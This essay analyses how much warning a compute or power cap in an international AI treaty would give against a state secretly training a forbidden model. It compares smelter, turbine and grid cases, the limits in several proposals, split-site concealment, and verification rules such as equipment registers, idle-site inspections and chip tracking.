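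A government may also be convinced long before it can persuade others, particularly if revealing its evidence would expose a spy. American officials, for example, said they had watched Iran's undeclared enrichment plant for several years before exposing it in September 2009.

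## From lead time to warning time under a treaty

The warning a power cap gives depends as much on the size of the training run the treaty forbids as on how quickly a state can add power. If the limit is 10^27 operations, the highest in the existing proposals, other governments would get at least about six months' warning in the three cases below. If the limit is 10^24, the lowest, a state with 100 MW of trailer-mounted turbines could finish its run before anyone found the site.

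### The calculation

Counting from the decision to cheat,

warning time = breakout time + run time − time to detection,

where run time is how long the chips must run to produce the forbidden result. The treaty holds if

warning time > time to confirm + time to respond.

Run time is simple arithmetic:

run time = operations needed ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization).

Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that peak rate, the figure Berg and Ho assumed for their American project. So 300,000 H100s, about as many as a 480 MW site can power, would perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 operations in about 2.3 hours and 10^27 in about 97 days.

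The time to confirm a violation and respond is harder to estimate because nobody has enforced an AI treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and members can escalate to disrupting the violator's project.

Confirmation might be slow too. Under the draft's third article, challenge inspections need consensus approval from an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Read literally, this lets either country block an inspection of itself. MIRI later said that either government could carry out inspections on suspicion, so this veto is probably unintended. But a dispute over the wording could use up weeks of warning time.

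Suppose inspectors need two months to confirm a violation, and governments need one month to agree on a response and three more to stop the chips. The treaty then needs more than six months' warning. A more cautious standard would be a year, the breakout time that the Iran deal aimed for.

### A smelter, a turbine site and a new power supply

The three cases are a 480 MW idle smelter (enough for roughly 300,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.25), 100 MW of mobile turbines (roughly 60,000) and 2 GW of new grid supply (roughly 1.2 million). All three assume that the state already has the chips. That assumption is generous to the state in the largest case, which needs almost twice as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025. For each case, the low estimate of warning time assumes a fast state and slow inspectors, and the high estimate assumes a slower state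 and inspectors at least as quick as those in the low estimate.

The smelter's breakout time is 13 months in the low case, where the government has transformers in storage, and about 28 months in the high case, which follows Hawesville's commercial pace. In the low case, the builders work inside the old potline buildings, and nobody becomes suspicious until cooling equipment appears in month 10. In the high case, observers start asking questions in month 6, when satellite images show demolition work.

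Four months is a reasonable minimum lead time for the turbines, since xAI took that long to set up its first Memphis data center in an existing factory. A state that has to build new halls needs about a year. In the high case, someone notices the turbines in month 3, as Southaven's neighbors did. In the low case, the site is remote, and a thermal satellite finds it in month 5, when it is already running.

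Adding two gigawatts of supply takes a state about two years if it builds power plants as fast as China does, and five if it has to wait for gas turbines. A project that large is hard to miss, so outsiders notice it after a year in either case.

| Case (all times in months) | Breakout | Detection | Run to 10^27 | Warning, limit of 10^27 | Warning, limit of 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
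| Smelter, low | 13 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Smelter, high | 28 | 6 | 3 | 25 | 22 |
| Turbines, low | 4 | 5 | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Turbines, high | 12 | 3 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| New grid supply, low | 24 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| New grid supply, high | 60 | 12 | 1 | 49 | 48 |

The detection dates are guesses, and every month of delay in noticing a site costs a month of warning.

With a limit of 10^27, the fast smelter conversion is the case with the least warning, barely more than a six-month response needs and well short of a year. The turbine site gives more warning, even though the state can build it three times as fast, because 60,000 H100s need 16 months to finish the run. A state could shorten the run by bringing in about 400 MW of turbines, as xAI did at Southaven. With that much power, and enough halls and chips to use it, the run would take four months and the warning would fall to three months.

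With a limit of 10^24, run time is almost zero, so warning time is roughly breakout time minus detection time. Inspectors have to find the site well before it starts up. In the low turbine case, they find it a month too late.

The table overstates the warning a treaty would give because of two simplifications. It assumes that each site starts up all at once, but a smelter's first halls could begin training months before the last ones opened. It also assumes that somebody eventually finds the site, but a state that carefully hid a 100 MW site might never be caught, and then there would be no warning.

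### Where the proposals set their limits

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid training runs above a stated size, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets it at 10^25. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* both set it at 10^27. The next table shows how long each site would take to reach these limits, with 10^26 added for comparison.

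| Total operations | 100 MW (60,000 H100s) | 480 MW (300,000 H100s) | 2 GW (1.2 million H100s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 12 hours | 2.3 hours | 35 minutes |
| 10^25 | 5 days | 23 hours | 6 hours |
| 10^26 | 49 days | 10 days | 2.4 days |
| 10^27 | 16 months | 97 days | 24 days |

A state could break the strictest draft sooner than the first row shows. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model, which 300,000 H100s would reach in 14 minutes. They count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so an 8-bit run would reach the limit in about half the time.

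Training a model with more than 10^24 operations would be a clear violation but probably not a disaster. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will allow a run of 10^24 operations to produce a more capable model by the time any agreement takes effect.

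By one estimate, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^26 in about two years and 10^24 in a little over six. After three years of such progress, the 100 MW turbine site could train in 18 days a model that would take it 16 months today. In the low case, the warning time before that model existed would fall from 15 months to zero.

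A single breakthrough could do much of this at once. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, according to another estimate in the draft. A second advance of that size would shorten the smelter's run from 97 days to 14. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as hardware. A power cap alone would have to be lowered every year to give the same warning, in addition to the reductions needed to offset more efficient chips.

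Limits on processing speed give some warning because they make training runs take longer. At 10^20 operations a second, the limit in Aguirre's proposal, a run of 10^27 operations takes at least 116 days. At the 10^19 in *A Narrow Path*, it takes more than three years. These limits are the closest the proposals come to a power cap, since 10^19 operations a second is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, which draw 13 MW. Scher and colleagues allow only 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and a cluster of that size would need five years to reach 10^24 operations. A state willing to break the limit on total training will also break the speed limit, so the speed limit helps mainly by making a large unregistered cluster illegal before anyone uses it. Inspectors then don't have to wait for a forbidden run.

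### Plan A's decade

A training run can break a treaty in hours, because a state is in violation as soon as it passes the limit. By contrast, Plan A estimates that a small hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and so gain a decisive advantage over other countries.

Astral Codex Ten applies the estimate to a project with the 1.5 percent of computing power that the two governments had failed to locate. In 2029 in the scenario, that would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as in the program under the dam. Rodriguez and Cox report a similar view from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan. He says about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that states can declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open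 ones.

The main assumption is that progress in AI depends heavily on computing power. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so a covert program with 500,000 has one two-hundredth of that computing power. Even if the rest of the world adds no more chips, the program would do about as much computing in ten years as everyone else's AI research does in 18 days.

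Plan A also has to keep algorithms from improving quickly, because the covert program can copy published ideas but can't copy chips. If the computing needed for a given result kept falling by a factor of three a year, the program would need only 4.8 years of progress to make up the factor of 200:

ln 200 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.8.

By then it could do with its own chips what the declared research fleet could do when the deal began. If restrictions halved the pace of algorithmic progress, to a factor of √3, or about 1.7, a year, reaching that point would take 9.6 years. This crude calculation suggests that the decade depends on slowing algorithmic progress as well as on finding chips. Plan A proposes to slow that progress and to let the declared projects advance mainly by adding computing power.

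The deal's starting date also matters. In the scenario, it begins about a year before AI systems can take over coding from people. If it began after AI systems were doing most of the research, a covert program would start with far better tools and could become dangerous much sooner.

Some readers think the claim would fail under a stricter treaty. In the online discussion of the plan, a member of the AI Futures Project team wrote that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would not gain much under Plan A, because everyone else would be advancing too, but might under a complete halt. The team member added that if negotiations lasted until 2040, such a project could have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. Another reader replied that chips mostly break after about five years of use, which would hurt a project that couldn't replace them,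 and thought it more than 70 percent likely that espionage would expose the project. These are informal guesses, but the point about chips deserves more attention, because a treaty that cut off new supplies would get safer as the hidden chips wore out.

If the decade is even roughly right, the time needed to power the chips hardly matters. If a project takes a year to build and ten more to succeed, discovering it after six years still leaves five years' warning. The months saved by using mobile turbines instead of a smelter matter only if the state could also reach a dangerous result within months. That could happen if hidden chips were a much larger share of the total, if algorithms improved quickly, or if the state only wanted to match a model that others already had.

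Under a power cap that allows a large declared industry, a state could also openly break the treaty with chips it has already declared. It would expel the inspectors and start training at data centers that have been running for years. Breakout time and detection time would both be close to zero, so the only warning would be the time the training run takes. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a related objection to Plan A, which pauses software progress while the world builds huge amounts of computing power. If the deal failed, that computing power would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centers built since the deal if it breaks down. Each side would have to trust the other to do this, or be able to destroy the other's data centers from outside.

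### One large site or many small ones

A state with 480 MW to hide could put it all at one smelter or divide it among twenty sites of 24 MW. Each small site is harder to spot, but inspectors have twenty chances to find one. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance of discovery in a year, the chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or 64 percent. Over three years it rises to 95 percent.

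Splitting the project across several sites helps the state only if each site becomes much less likely to be discovered. If a single large site has a 50 percent chance of discovery in a year, twenty small sites reduce the chance that at least one is discovered only if each has a chance below 3.4 percent.

These figures assume that each site's chance of being found is independent of the others', which is doubtful because the same agencies would search for all twenty with the same methods. Suppose nobody knows how good those methods are, and the chance of finding each site is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent. The average chance per site is still 5 percent, but the chance of finding at least one falls from 64 to 52 percent. In the extreme case, where one disguise either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the chance of finding at least one is only 5 percent. A cheating state would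 have good reason to test its disguise on one site before building the other nineteen.

Links between the sites help inspectors once they have found one. MIRI argues that inspecting one site could produce evidence that exposes the rest of the network. If the sites are unconnected, inspectors find one of the twenty in an average year. If the first discovery exposes all of them, the 64 percent annual chance of discovery means the state loses almost 13 sites a year on average (0.64 × 20). An additional 10 percent chance that someone who runs the network talks would raise the chance of discovery from 64 to 68 percent.

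MIRI considered a much more extreme version, with tens of thousands of tiny sites, each below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. At that scale, 300,000 H100s would need 18,750 sites, each drawing about 21 kW, which is less than many shops use. No power rule would catch an individual site. But technicians would have to visit each one for setup and maintenance, and if each site independently had even a 0.01 percent chance of being discovered in a year, there would be an 85 percent chance that at least one was. MIRI's simulations suggested that its added limit on chip memory would force a cheat to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost.

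However, if other states find one of the twenty small sites and shut it down while the rest keep working, the run takes only about 5 percent longer. Warning time begins with the first discovery, but other states may have to find several more sites before they can prove what the state is doing, and probably most of the sites before they can stop the run. Using many small sites may therefore shorten the useful warning time even when it makes early discovery more likely.

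### Rules that would lengthen the warning

A treaty can lengthen the warning by slowing the state down or by helping inspectors notice sooner. Nuclear arms control has decades of experience with detection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that a system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons program involved came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. After Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the rules. The strongest systems have no known major failure, but they have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. A power cap checked only by reading the meters at declared data centers would miss undeclared ones, as the early nuclear inspections did.

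The broadest remedy would be to require every user above, say, 10 MW to declare its location, its power connection, its normal consumption from all sources and what it makes. An undeclared 50 MW load would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove that it was running AI chips. Nuclear agreements called Additional Protocols similarly require states to declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear plants.

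Random visits to declared sites would work better against a scattered project than a concentrated one. Suppose a country declares 2,000 large loads and inspectors visit 200 of them a year, chosen at random. A single data center hidden at a declared factory has a 10 percent chance of being visited in a given year. If there are twenty, each at a different factory, inspectors have an 88 percent chance of visiting at least one. Satellites are better at finding a single large site, so the two methods complement each other.

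Visits to idle energized sites would probably give the most warning for the least effort, since there are few of them. If inspectors visited every closed smelter, retired power station and vacated data center once every three months, they would find the fast smelter conversion by month 3 instead of month 10, and the warning before a run of 10^27 would rise from 6 months to 13.

A stricter rule would require owners to remove the large transformers from idle sites. The delay this added would depend on whether the state makes its own transformers. A state that does would wait a year for replacements and take three months to install them, so the conversion would take 15 months instead of 13. A state that imports them would wait two and a half years, and the conversion would take 33 months.

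Extending a register of mobile turbines to heavy-duty turbines and large transformers would make it harder to move any of this equipment unnoticed. Owners would report each machine's serial number and location, and give notice before moving it. According to Baker, nuclear treaties have used unique identifiers and continuous monitoring at the gates of declared facilities. Inspectors could use both at turbine and transformer factories. A register is most valuable for mobile turbines. If a missing trailer led inspectors to the site in month 1 instead of month 5, they would have three months' warning in the low case, even under a treaty with a limit of 10^24.

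| Rule | Low case it improves | Warning before | Warning after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly visits to idle sites | smelter, limit of 10^27 | 6 months | 13 months |
| No transformers at idle sites, state makes its own | smelter, limit of 10^27 | 6 months | 8 months |
| No transformers at idle sites, state imports | smelter, limit of 10^27 | 6 months | 26 months |
| Register of mobile turbines | turbines, limit of 10^24 | none | 3 months |

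Registering transformers would take more work but seems feasible. The factories expected to open in 2026 alone could make about 2,000 transformers a year if each transformer were rated at 100 megavolt-amperes. A worldwide register would also have to include the transformers already installed. The main weakness is that a state with its own factories could build some units without registering them, so inspectors would have to monitor the factories too. The same applies to turbines, though fewer countries make them.

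A state that stockpiles transformers before signing a treaty does not have to wait for them afterwards. A treaty could limit stockpiles, but a limit low enough to matter would leave a large country unable to repair its grid. Spares for just 2 percent of the United States' average load would be enough for 10 GW, or about twenty sites the size of Hawesville. A better rule would let countries keep their spares, but only under seal in declared warehouses. Inspectors could check the seals every few months, and a missing transformer would be an early warning. A numerical limit would make more sense for a small importer, which might need only a few spares.

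In an open dash, only the rules that removed or sealed equipment would lengthen the warning.

### Chips first, with power as a second check

Scher and Thiergart would put most of this effort into chips. Their argument is strongest for new chips, because the supply chain is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, they have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. If tracking fails, governments can halt production at a handful of plants. Many more factories make transformers, and nearly all transformers go to users who have nothing to do with AI.

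Ten thousand missing AI chips are also stronger evidence of a hidden AI project than a missing transformer, which might be at a steel mill. If governments could afford only one system, they should choose chip tracking.

Even Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring should cover both chips and data centers in practice, and monitoring power is useful because a chip count can fail. The count is least reliable for chips bought before the treaty, including the hundreds of thousands smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total, so adding well-tracked new chips does not reduce it. A power check needs no sales records. If the chip count has a 20 percent chance of missing a large hidden cluster and power checks have a 50 percent chance, there is a 10 percent chance that both miss it, provided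 that their failures are unrelated. A state that had hidden its chips well would probably take care to hide its power use too, so the true benefit is smaller, although hiding both is harder than hiding one.

The second check would mostly burden companies outside the AI industry. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the first equipment for verifying chip use would cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. AI companies would pay most of that. Power rules would affect aluminum smelters, chemical plants, steelworks and utilities, which would have to admit foreign inspectors and report figures useful to competitors. For example, competitors could infer much about a smelter's costs from its electricity use per tonne. In nuclear negotiations, Baker found pressure to protect commercial secrets, limit disruption and preserve national industries'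 competitiveness, and a treaty that covered thousands of ordinary factories would probably face more of it.

The visits need not be expensive. If each cost $100,000, which is a guess, 200 a year would cost $20 million. Delays in approving spares could cost much more, since a factory that lost its transformer in a fire could not wait weeks for permission to replace it. The treaty could let owners install spares immediately in an emergency and report them within a few days, which would barely shorten the warning time.

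Governments could exempt most factories from reporting by setting the threshold at 100 MW instead of 10 MW, but this would be reasonable only if hidden chips were mostly old. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth Omaha building in 2028, 100 MW of IT power could run about 500,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the covert program under the dam in Plan A has.
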